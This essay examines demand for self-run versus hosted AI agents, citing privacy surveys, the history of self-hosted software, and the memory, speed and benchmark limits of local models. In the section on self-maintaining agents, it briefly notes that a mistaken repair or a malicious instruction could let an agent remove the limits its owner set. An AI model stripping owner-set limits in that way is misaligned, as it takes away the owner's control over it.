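More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's provider trained on their conversations.

Zou argues that the gap between concern and action comes mainly from ignorance, based on a regression of how many of five protective measures people had used, such as temporary chats, deleting their history or paying for a more private plan. Knowing the provider's training policy was associated with using 0.34 more measures. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more, so a two-point difference in concern corresponded to about the same increase as knowing the policy. All the factors in the regression explained only 18% of the variation between people.

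The regression doesn't establish that knowing the training policy leads people to change their settings. People who care enough to change them are likely to learn the policy while doing so, since the two tend to be in the same place. If that is what happened, teaching everyone else the policy would have much less effect than the regression suggests.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2018) reports a field experiment at MIT that tested the effect of information more directly, with real choices. Students who were due to receive bitcoin first had to pick a digital wallet to hold it. The wallets differed in how well they hid transactions from the public, the government and an intermediary (a company between the user and the payment). The researchers listed the wallets in random order and gave half the students extra information about the trade-offs.

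The order in which the wallets were listed had a large effect on the students' choices. When the wallet that best hid transactions from an intermediary was listed first, 29% of the students chose it, compared with 15% when it was listed further down. Likewise, the share choosing the wallet with the best protection from the public fell from 78% to 65% when it wasn't listed first, and the share choosing the one with the best protection from the government fell from 12% to 8%.

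Extra information raised the share of students who chose the best protection from the public and from the government, but lowered the share who chose the wallet with the best protection from an intermediary. Among students who saw that wallet first, the share fell from 38% to 19%. Perhaps the information made the disadvantages of doing without a company clearer. The journal version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), concludes that telling people more about the trade-offs doesn't stop them from acting against their stated preferences. This is better evidence about whether information changes behaviour than Zou's regression, although it comes from students at one university choosing an unfamiliar product.

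Of the wallets in the experiment, the one that hid the most from an intermediary is the most like a local agent. Its share roughly halved when people had to look further down a list to find it, and installing a self-run agent takes far more effort than that. But the result also suggests that low use of self-run agents today may understate demand. If a computer came with a local agent as the first option on the screen, many more people might use it, including some who had never thought about privacy.

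Athey and colleagues also tested whether a small incentive would get students to share private information. They asked students for their closest friends' email addresses and offered half of them pizza for doing so. The share who gave only invalid addresses was 5.3% without the offer and 2.5% with it, and students who cared more than average about privacy were no more resistant. The slides correctly describe this as a 54% decrease, but almost 95% of students who weren't offered pizza still gave at least one valid address.

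In a third test, some students read a passage about email encryption that had nothing to do with how private their wallet was. They appeared slightly less likely to avoid surveillance, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that irrelevant reassurance makes people less cautious is therefore much weaker than the evidence on list order.

Researchers often call this mismatch between what people say and do the privacy paradox. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people only appear to give their privacy away for free. The wallet experiment is consistent with that argument, because a student who takes the first wallet on the list may not have compared its privacy with anything. The choice is therefore weak evidence of how much that student values privacy. It is still some evidence of how people are likely to choose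 an agent, since they will often make that choice just as quickly.

Even in a careful choice, the value people put on privacy may depend on what they start with. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with two gift cards, an anonymous one worth $10 and a trackable one worth $12. People tended to keep whichever card they started with, so those with the anonymous card acted as if anonymity were worth more than $2, and those with the trackable card acted as if it were worth less. This resembles the endowment effect seen in experiments with coffee mugs. If it carries over to AI, people who grow up with private agents could demand a lot of money to give them up, while people who grow up with hosted agents would pay little to leave them.

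The same paper summarises an experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues in which participants could decide which of their survey answers the researchers would publish. This control led people to disclose more sensitive information. Privacy settings in a hosted assistant might likewise encourage people to tell it more, even if they can't control what the provider does with the data.

Using a service may also make people less interested in alternatives. In Zou's survey, people who had used an assistant were more likely to rank it among their three most trusted than people who had only heard of it, by 24 percentage points for ChatGPT and 35 for Claude. Zou can't tell whether use builds trust or people use the services they already trust. If use builds trust, a company's customers will become less interested in running their own agents the longer they stay.

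### People who say they run a local model

Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people for *"AI is from the devil." Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing*. Of these, 122 said they used both a local model and hosted chatbots, 41 used only a local model, 138 used only hosted chatbots, and 121 used neither.

The researchers let people choose more than one reason for using a local model.

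| Reason | People who also used hosted chatbots | People who used only a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 59% | 54% |
| Privacy | 50% | 54% |
| Performance | 36% | 44% |
| Price | 33% | 24% |
| Other | 6% | 2% |

Availability here includes having an assistant when the internet connection is poor. Privacy came second or equal first, but Zufferey and colleagues note that fewer people might have mentioned it if they had written their own answers instead of ticking boxes. The list didn't include ownership or control. Few people chose "other", so either these motives were uncommon or people counted them under availability and privacy. For example, a person who wants an assistant that no company can switch off could reasonably tick "availability".

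People who used both local and hosted assistants shared more personal information with hosted chatbots than people who used only hosted ones. Among hosted-only users, 54% had never shared anything about their mental health with a hosted chatbot, compared with 20% of those who also had a local model. The two groups were about equally worried about privacy. The most likely explanation is that people with a local model were more enthusiastic about AI, since more than 70% of them used hosted chatbots every day, against about 42% of hosted-only users. Most people with a local model used it alongside a hosted service rather than as a replacement for one.

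There is good reason to doubt that everyone in the local groups ran a local model. Zufferey and colleagues screened 1,993 English speakers around the world to find participants. Six percent said they used only a local model, and 36% of those who used hosted chatbots said they also used a local one. Together, these two groups made up more than a third of everyone screened, and three quarters of those screened in South Africa. The researchers didn't ask which model or software people used, so some respondents may have counted an app installed on their phone as local.

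Across the 21 countries with the most respondents, people were more likely to report using a local model where internet connections were slower (a correlation of −0.62). This is consistent with people wanting an assistant that works offline, but running a good local model takes a fairly powerful computer, and those are often scarcer in countries with slow connections. The pattern could also arise because misunderstanding was more common in some countries. The 41 people who reported only local use are too few to show which explanation is right.

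Of the 103 people who explained why they did not use a chatbot, 65% said they had no need or opportunity, and 10% mentioned a lack of trust, either in how companies would treat their data or in the answers. Concerns about control therefore kept few of them from using chatbots, but an agent that can read a mailbox and make payments might put off more people.

When Zufferey and colleagues asked users what would make them stop using hosted chatbots, 53% gave a privacy-related reason, such as a leak or the sale of their data, and 15% mentioned a price increase. Some said they would leave if a service stored their personal data, but hosted services can already store whatever people type in, so these users either didn't know this or wouldn't really leave.

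Some people can also choose an assistant run by an institution they belong to. Yang, Wang and Schaub surveyed 260 students and staff at the University of Michigan, which has its own AI tools, for *Privacy Perceptions in the Use of ChatGPT Across Different Contexts*. Respondents rated the university's tools higher on privacy and transparency, but preferred commercial ones for accuracy and efficiency. Paid commercial tools also scored significantly higher on satisfaction. People can evidently recognise that one assistant is more private and still prefer another. The survey also suggests that people who distrust AI companies may not need to run their own assistant if an organisation they trust will run one for them.

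### Developers and firms

Developers have more skill and often more money than households, so they are better able to act on a wish for control. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models*, half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones.

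Published accounts of this survey give different sample sizes. The full sample was 1,494 developers. Mozilla's announcement gives the figure as "950+", which probably refers to the 954 professional developers whose answers SlashData broke down by company size. The table of difficulties with open models in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 1,411 developers.

Developers are less likely to take open models than closed ones beyond the trial stage. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in a product or service that people use, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. But more developers used open models in the first place. As a share of everyone surveyed, about 40% had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one, which reduces the headline gap of 12 points to about 5.

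The 79% also includes developers who only rent open models from an inference provider, so it shows that developers like open models, but not how many want to run them themselves.

Developers who choose open models do so mostly for practical reasons. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that 30% gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy. Similar shares of buyers prioritized licensing terms and ownership, which SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero described as a sign of "a clear shift toward control and flexibility" over raw capability. But one survey can't show a shift, and most buyers in it didn't prioritize ownership.

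When Mozilla and SlashData asked developers about difficulties with open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance, and 23% the work of deploying and scaling. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Privacy attracts some developers to open models but is a difficulty for others once they use them, because a firm that runs its own model also has to protect it. The 17% figure may understate concerns about performance, since developers who thought open models too weak may never have tried them. But developers who had given up on open models also mainly blamed integration and upkeep (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*).

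Large firms put open models into production hardly more often than small firms do, even though they could presumably pay to solve these problems. The rate rises from 53% of users at small businesses to 57% at large enterprises, while for closed models it rises from 54% to 73%. SlashData takes this to mean that the tools for running open models are too immature for money to help much. Large firms may instead have less reason to take on the work because they can negotiate contracts with closed-model companies that give them enough privacy and support. Shrivastava cites Mozilla's report as finding that AI projects reached production 67% of the time with help from an established vendor and 33% when organisations built everything themselves, which fits either explanation.

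Firms have another motive that households seldom mention, the fear of depending on one supplier. OpenLogic's *2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) surveyed 712 people who work with open-source software of all kinds, not just AI. Of these, 55% gave avoiding vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too costly, as a reason for using open source. That share was 68% higher than a year earlier, which implies it was about 33% then.

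Cost was still the top reason for using open source in the report, with 62% of respondents naming the lack of licence fees and lower overall cost, according to ADMIN's *Avoiding Vendor Lock-in Surges as a Top Reason for Using Open Source* (2026). This contradicts the claim that "Control has replaced cost" in *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part*, published by the Eclipse Foundation, which helped to produce the report. The survey also included more users of the programming language PHP than the previous year's, many of them at very small companies, which may explain some of the rise in concern about lock-in. Everyone in the survey already used open source, so it can't show how many firms care about lock-in but buy closed software anyway.

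Firms that use open source still have upkeep to do. In companies with more than 5,000 employees, 60% of respondents spent at least half their time on maintenance, production problems and fixing bugs. A household that runs its own agent takes on similar work on a smaller scale, without dedicated staff.

Firms in the European Union and the United Kingdom were the most concerned about lock-in, with 63% naming it, compared with 51% in North America. But Western Europe is one of only two regions in Mozilla's survey where more developers use closed models than open ones. Carey puts the use of open models there at 70%, compared with 89% in Greater China and East Asia. The surveys reached different people, though, and developers in China have strong domestic open models and limited access to American closed ones.

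## What happened with earlier software that people could run themselves

Long before AI agents existed, people were choosing whether to run software themselves or leave it to someone else. Unlike answering a survey, making these choices meant spending money and time, and sometimes losing contact with friends. Running it yourself became normal for some kinds of software, while for other kinds a few large hosts ended up running most of it.

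### Personal computers and Linux

In the 1960s and 1970s, most people who used a computer shared one that their employer or university owned, and they connected to it through a terminal. Personal computers were far weaker than these shared machines, but their owners never had to wait for a turn or ask permission to install a program. In 1979, the spreadsheet VisiCalc gave businesses a practical reason to buy a personal computer, because an accountant could change one figure in a budget and see every total update at once. The US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of American households in 1984 and in 51% in 2000. Owners had to make backups and deal with viruses, but most households had no shared machine they could use instead.

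People still have computers at home, but much of the software they use now runs on companies' servers. Someone who reads Gmail and edits Google documents in a browser owns a powerful computer but uses it much like a terminal.

Linux is a free operating system whose code anyone can copy and change. It belongs to the Unix family of systems, which now run most websites. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of operating systems for websites* (2026) reports that Unix systems ran 67.2% of websites in January 2015 and Windows ran 32.8%. By September 2026, the shares were 92.0% and 8.2%, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of operating systems for websites* (2026). Linux's own share is less certain because the specific system on many Unix servers can't be identified. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026) identifies Linux on 61.7% of websites.

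Linux had 4.39% of worldwide desktop use in June 2026, compared with 56.55% for Windows, according to Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026). These figures come from StatCounter, which estimates shares from website visits, and they are unreliable. It's FOSS's *Linux Market Share Statistics [March 2026 Report]* (2026) gives StatCounter's figure for Linux as only 2.88% a few months earlier. In North America, Linux's share jumped from 5.52% in June to 10.65% in July, but much of the jump was probably reclassification. Slashdot's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surpasses 10% in North America* (2026) reports that an "Unknown" category made up 9.24% of use in June and then shrank.

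The same software did so much better on servers because companies had more to gain from it than home users did and could run it more easily. A company with a thousand servers saves a thousand licence fees, a few paid administrators can maintain all the machines with the same scripts, and visitors to a website don't care which system runs it. A home user has one computer and no administrator, has usually paid for Windows already as part of the computer's price, and may need a program that works only on Windows.

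Much of Linux's success has also been on other people's hardware, because many website owners rent their servers from hosting companies. They can change companies and keep the same software, as can someone who uses an open-weight model through an inference provider.

### Email

Email is an open standard, so anyone who owns a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, can run a server that exchanges mail with every other mail server. Fewer and fewer domain owners do. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) examined the domains that accept mail among the million most popular on the web. The share running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google now receives the mail for 21.8% of these domains, Microsoft for 16.8%, and the next largest company for 1.9%.

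Berezin's figures for self-hosting are probably too high because they rely on the name of the mail server in a domain's public records, which can mislead. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company whose server name contains its own domain but leads to a machine run by Google. The study therefore also used scans in which mail servers identified themselves. By this stricter method, self-hosting fell from 11.7% of 93,538 popular domains in 2017 to 7.9% in 2021. The two studies give different rates of self-hosting, but both found a steep decline.

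Popular domains often belong to organisations with technical staff. Of 580,537 .com domains that Liu and colleagues drew at random, only 1,836 (about 0.3%) ran their own mail server. Even this figure leaves out people who have no domain and use a Gmail address.

Spam explains much of the decline in people running their own mail servers. Because anybody can send email, receiving servers have to filter mail by how trustworthy the sender appears. Home internet connections often have addresses that change, and *Serverless Electronic Mail* (2020) explains that this makes a mail server on such a connection unreachable for incoming mail and causes other servers to treat its outgoing mail as suspect. Berezin notes that even a properly installed new server has trouble getting large volumes of mail accepted, and that the problem gets worse for the remaining independent operators as others leave.

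Security also pushed people towards large hosts. *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020), a report by the security company Rapid7, describes attackers trying about 7,500 different usernames on mail servers, the most common of them thousands of times each, and advises organisations to move to a professional provider if they can. The hosted alternatives were also very good. Gmail was free, filtered spam well and offered far more storage than most people had seen before. Self-hosting gave people privacy and independence, but it let them do very little with their mail that Gmail users couldn't.

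Many organisations used Google or Microsoft for email despite the risk that a foreign government could access it. American law can compel both companies to hand over customers' mail wherever it is stored, yet Liu and colleagues found that 65% of popular Brazilian domains used one of the two. The researchers can't tell whether these organisations accepted the risk or never thought about it.

### Mastodon

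Mastodon is a social network similar to Twitter (now X), made up of thousands of independent servers. Anyone can set up a server, and its users can follow people on the others. At the end of 2021, Mastodon (2021) counted 244,634 active users on 2,551 servers. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and more than a million people registered with Mastodon within about two weeks.

Most of the people who joined during the wave didn't stay. *Growth of the Fediverse (20260802)* (2026), a compilation of automatic counts, gives a peak of 2.74 million monthly active users. The number of active users had fallen to 1.51 million by the start of 2024 and to 938,000 by the end of that year, according to Mastodon's annual report. The compilation gives 836,360 for August 2026, though a second tracker puts the recent figure at 966,610. The network is still more than three times as large as it was before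 the wave, and it grew by 20% in the past year.

A social network is of little use without the people one wants to follow. In *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), Zia, He and colleagues tracked 136,009 Twitter users who opened Mastodon accounts. On average, only 6% of the people these users followed on Twitter had also opened one. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) examined about 2,000 very active users and found that 99% still posted on Twitter in the month after joining Mastodon. Their average number of tweets fell by only 5%. They had added an alternative without giving up the original, as had most of the people who reported using a local model in Zufferey and colleagues' survey.

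Those who did join gathered on the larger servers. Zia and colleagues found 96% of their migrants on the largest quarter of servers. The largest, mastodon.social, had 263,283 active users in September 2026 (mastodon.help, 2026), or 27% to 31% of the August totals. Very few people had a server to themselves. Zia and colleagues report that 13% of servers had a single user, which would be about 380 people, or 0.3% of the migrants, if that share holds across all 2,879 servers the migrants joined.

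Small servers have often been unreliable. In *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) followed 4,328 servers for 15 months in 2017 and 2018. Over a fifth went offline for good, and 11% were unavailable for half the period. Newcomers also have trouble judging which server to join, though they can avoid the choice by joining the best-known one. One participant in Mastodon's *Discovery Week 2026* said, "I don't want to think about which instance [server] is the most popular."

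Running a server for other people also takes money and moderation. sfba.social, a server for the San Francisco Bay Area, costs about $982 a month, which its users cover with donations. The organisation behind Mastodon handled 49,419 reports on its two servers in 2024 and suspended 113,728 accounts. In return, operators can set their own rules and no single owner can change the whole network, but these benefits appeal mostly to people who care about how a social network is governed.

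Even independent servers often use the same hosting companies. Ben Cox's research, which Willison summarises in *Where is all of the fediverse?*, found that two of these companies, Hetzner and OVH, host a sizeable part of the network.

Raman and colleagues calculated that failures at five hosting networks could cut the largest connected group from 92% of users to 46%.

### Cryptocurrency

People can hold their own cryptocurrency with little routine work. They keep a private key, a secret number that authorises payments, and can do so even if nobody else does. Yet many people leave their coins with the exchange where they bought them, which then holds the keys. Nobody knows exactly how many do this, because exchanges pool customers' coins.

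People who keep bitcoins on exchanges have had strong reasons to move them to wallets they control. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt in 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, of which it later found 200,000. FTX collapsed in 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. But people who lose the key to their own wallet can't have it reset, as they could a forgotten exchange password. The data firm Chainalysis has estimated that about a fifth of the bitcoins that existed around 2020 were lost or stranded. Leaving coins on an exchange is also the default, and the MIT students' choice of bitcoin wallets showed how much the first option on a list can matter.

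### Home Assistant and WordPress

Home Assistant is free software that controls lights, heating, locks and other devices from a computer in the house. In November 2021, 100,000 installations reported their use (Home Assistant, 2021), and by August 2026 its public statistics showed 661,006. Reporting is voluntary, and the project believes that fewer than a quarter of users do it, which would put the total above 2.6 million. The *2025 Annual Report* of the Open Home Foundation, the non-profit that owns the project, gives a more cautious figure of 2.28 million households, up 28% in a year.

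*Anonymous and open to all* (Schulz and Bostan, 2026) reports on a survey of 8,616 users of Home Assistant, smart-home software that people can run themselves. Among those who chose the software, 89.3% gave local control as a reason, 84.0% its open code and 81.7% the ability to customise it. Only about a third had started their smart home with Home Assistant, so most had tried something else first. The hosted systems from Google, Amazon and Apple are easier to set up, but Home Assistant can combine devices that don't otherwise work together, and many of its functions continue when the internet connection fails. Owners also know that companies can withdraw a service. In 2016, Nest shut down the service behind its Revolv home hubs, and the hubs, which had cost about $300, stopped working.

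These users are far from typical. Of the people who mainly ran the system, 78.3% worked or studied in technology or engineering. The survey was in English and took over 40 minutes on average, so it probably overrepresents the most committed. The survey also found that one person usually maintains the system while everyone else in the home lives with it. Schulz and Bostan cite studies in which this person gained outsized control and others felt watched. If one of the two adults in the household with the shared mailbox ran its agent, the other might be overseen by their partner instead of by a company.

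WordPress, a free program for building websites, reached far more people. Its share of all websites rose from 13.1% in 2011 to 30% in March 2018, according to W3Techs. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that its share fell from 43.6% in January 2025 to 41.9% in May 2026, while most of its rivals held steady or grew. A WordPress owner can change the design, add features and move the whole site to another company. Visitors need only a browser, so nobody else has to adopt the software.

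WordPress needs regular updates and protection against break-ins, but site owners can pay someone else to provide them. TechRadar's *WordPress now powers 40% of the world's websites* lists several companies that host or manage WordPress sites, including Bluehost, DreamHost and WP Engine. Owners can therefore control their software without running the machine it's on, though that control has limits. During a dispute that began in September 2024, the central WordPress site cut off WP Engine's customers from the usual source of updates.

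### When running it yourself spread

The cases differ in what users gained, how much work they had to do and how far they depended on other people.

| Software | Gain over the alternative | Upkeep | Dependence on others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Large | Moderate | Low | Most households own one |
| Linux on servers | Large | Paid staff do it | Low | Runs most websites |
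| Linux on desktops | Small for most people | Moderate | Some programs need Windows | About 4% of desktop use |
| Own mail server | Mostly privacy and independence | Heavy | Other servers must accept the mail | Share has halved since 2016 |
| Own Mastodon server | Own rules | Heavy | Friends must join the network | Very rare |
| Own cryptocurrency keys | Protection if an exchange fails | Light, but errors are permanent | Low | Many people use exchanges instead |
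| Home Assistant | Large for enthusiasts | Moderate | Low | Over 2 million households |
| WordPress | Large | Hosting companies can do it | Low | About 42% of websites |

Control alone was rarely enough to make people run their own software. Running a mail server gives people plenty of control, but they gave that up for a service that did the same job with less trouble. Where running your own system did become common, it usually let people do something that the alternative made difficult, such as using a computer whenever they liked or connecting lights and heating from different manufacturers.

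People generally ran their own software only if the upkeep was light or somebody else did it. Linux needed administrators on servers too, but companies could spread the administrators' wages over many machines. WordPress owners could pay a host to do the upkeep. Home Assistant is the main exception, but most of its users have technical skills and may enjoy the work.

Software that people ran themselves also did better when it didn't depend on other people's cooperation. A WordPress site works for every reader from the first day, while a Mastodon account is dull until friends join. People can email each other whatever service they use, but someone who runs their own mail server still needs strangers' servers to accept its messages, so the open standard didn't make them independent.

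Cryptocurrency suggests that people will run software themselves only if they can also recover from their mistakes. Keeping a key takes almost no effort, but someone who loses it can't get their money back. People may reasonably prefer the small risk that a company holding their money fails to the risk of losing it all through their own mistake.

### Agents that maintain themselves

A self-run agent depends fairly little on other people, because it can read ordinary email and use ordinary websites. The household's friends, plumber and electricity company don't need to change anything. It is less clear that a self-run agent can do more than a hosted one. The household can choose its own model and rewrite the harness, but a hosted agent will also sort the mail and pay the bills. Unless the self-run agent can do something useful that providers forbid or neglect, it resembles a private mail server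 more than a personal computer.

Agents differ most from earlier software in upkeep. A mail server can't diagnose why its messages bounce, but an agent can read an error log, look up the fault, edit a settings file and test the result. It could also install updates, check backups and warn its owner before a disk fills up. These tasks make up much of the work that drove people away from self-hosting.

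An hour of upkeep a month raises the extra cost of the household's self-run agent from $15 to $39. If the agent did three quarters of that work, the extra cost would fall to $21. That is close to the $20.63 a month at which Zou's respondents valued the full package of promises, but still more than the highest average control premium from the laboratory, $15. Self-maintenance would therefore make running an agent reasonable for many more people, though still not an obvious choice for most.

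However, an agent can't repair itself if an update stops it from starting. The owner then needs another agent, and the easiest to reach may be a hosted one. Hetzscholdt, for example, relied on ChatGPT while setting up a local model. An agent that maintains itself must also be able to change its own software and permissions, so a mistaken repair or a malicious instruction could remove the limits the owner set. OpenClaw users still do a good deal of the repair work themselves.

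Labour was only part of the pressure towards large hosts. Even if an agent configured a mail server perfectly, Google might still not trust mail from a home connection. If banks and shops began to accept agents only from providers they recognised, self-run agents would face the same problem. The tools that agents use may also end up with a few hosts. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), which measures concentration among servers that offer tools to agents, cites research showing that market forces have pushed independent website operators towards shared infrastructure.

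If agents had already made self-hosting much easier, use of other self-hosted software should also be rising, since an agent can maintain a mail server too. Home Assistant and Mastodon are growing, but the share of domains with their own mail server fell by another half a percentage point in the thirty days before 18 July 2026. It may be too early to see an effect, and easier upkeep would not solve problems with spam filters. Agents can also reduce hosting companies' costs, which could make hosted services cheaper.

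### How far the comparison holds

These few well-known cases were chosen after their outcomes were known. With four conditions and eight rows in a table, it is easy to explain every result, and less famous software might fit the conditions badly. The outcomes are also hard to compare, since a share of websites, a count of households and a number of monthly users measure different things. Linux's small share of desktops is weak evidence about hosted services, because it competed with Windows, which also runs on the user's own machine.

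Unlike these earlier programs, a hosted agent may see a person's mail, calendar, files and payments together, and can infer things that no single account would reveal. People could therefore value control over their agents more than they valued control over their email. But most people let large companies host their email even though it included messages from clinics, lawyers and banks. Greater privacy risks will increase demand for self-run agents only if people notice the risks and find providers' promises inadequate.

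An agent acts in its owner's name, which could push people toward or away from controlling it themselves. Someone might refuse to let a company's software sign contracts or answer their family, and want an agent whose instructions only they can change. But if the agent pays the wrong person or sends a private letter to a client, its owner may be unable to undo the harm. That risk, like the risk of losing a cryptocurrency key, is a reason to want a company that can step in, check the agent's actions and perhaps share the blame.

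## Tests of what a personally owned model can do and what it costs

People who run WordPress or Home Assistant themselves run the same program a company would. With AI models this is often impossible, because the best ones are too large for a home computer. Someone who wants to own the model as well as the harness has to accept a smaller model and needs a machine that can run it.

### What limits a local model

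A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The space they need is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the bits that store each one and divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. For a model with 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, that is

30 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 60 billion bytes, or 60 gigabytes.

The model doesn't fit in the 32 gigabytes of memory on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card. Storing it at 4 bits per parameter reduces it to 15 gigabytes, which leaves more than half of the card's memory free.

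Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits by rounding them. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Each small group of weights has its own scale, which limits the damage from rounding but adds a little to the 15 gigabytes. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of quantisation on a 4-billion-parameter model running on an iPhone 16 Pro. It answered 42.5% of test questions correctly at 16 bits and 38.0% at 4 bits, while the time per answer fell from 92.5 seconds to 36.8. They conclude that a large model at 4 bits beats a smaller one at higher precision. But TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes "brain damage" in a 27-billion-parameter model reduced to only 1 bit.

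Speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. The processor has to read all of a standard model's weights once for each token. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 36 tokens a second with the 15-gigabyte 4-bit model (546 ÷ 15) and 9 with the 16-bit one. Data-centre chips have roughly 9 to 15 times as much bandwidth.

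A mixture-of-experts model runs faster because it reads only some of its weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 18 gigabytes, but generating a token requires reading only about 1.5 gigabytes. This approach can reduce quality. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, compared two earlier Qwen models and recommended the one that uses all 27 billion of its weights, describing it as slower but more powerful than the 35-billion-parameter mixture.

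The memory left over limits the context length, which is how much text the model can take into account at once. The computer stores intermediate results for every token in the context so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token at 16 bits. Each token then takes up 64 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 megabytes, so the 17 gigabytes free on the gaming card have room for about 65,000 tokens. That is plenty for a conversation, but an agent fills it much faster because its context also holds its instructions, tool descriptions, the letters it has read and the result of every step so far. Newer designs store less per token, and Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts up to a million tokens, which would take about 260 gigabytes in the older design.

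### How far the best open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap widens between releases. For example, Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

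Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI reported in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, reported in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on its own cyber tests of slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

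Some of the differences come from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably better evidence of how a model will handle a household's own mail. Raschka's 93 days may therefore be too optimistic. But even a model half a year behind can be very capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

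Hardly anyone could run these leading models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so it needs 1.5 terabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. That is nearly three times the memory of the largest desktop machines that Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe. A household can rent a model three months behind the frontier from an inference provider, but a model it runs on its own computer will be further behind.

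### What fits on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in practice might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

The newest model of this size is Qwen4-35B-A3B. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that it scored 25 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the highest of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Its predecessor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 20, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28. The leading models scored much higher in October, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

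The best home-sized model now scores about 43% as high as Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. In Epoch AI's data from August 2025, the best home-sized model scored 53 and GPT-5 scored 69, or 77% as high. Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index since then, so the comparison doesn't prove that home models have fallen further behind, but it gives some reason to doubt that the 6-to-12-month estimate still holds.

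Ahmad Osman's forecast also implies a longer lag. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Osman predicted that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 in about 18 months, and called this estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 is among the models AISI placed four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tests. If Osman is right, home users will reach that level about two years after the closed frontier did. That is a long time in AI, but a household may not need a recent model for simple tasks such as sorting mail.

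Saad-Falcon and colleagues provide the best evidence on everyday questions. They gave more than 20 local models about a million queries, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. A local model succeeded on a ChatGPT prompt if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. On the other queries, it had to give the correct answer.

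The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of queries, and the best of 2025, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3%. GPT-OSS-120B needs far more memory than a gaming card has, but Qwen3-32B, which fits on one at 4-bit precision, succeeded on 69.5%. The study's headline figure of 88.7% is the share of queries that at least one of the local models got right. A household can't know in advance which model that will be, so about 70% is more realistic.

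The 70% applies only to queries that need a single reply. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a small test of agents, with 80 command-line tasks and 165 general tasks that required tools.

| Model on an Apple M4 Max | Command-line tasks completed | General tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | Not tested | 6.4% |

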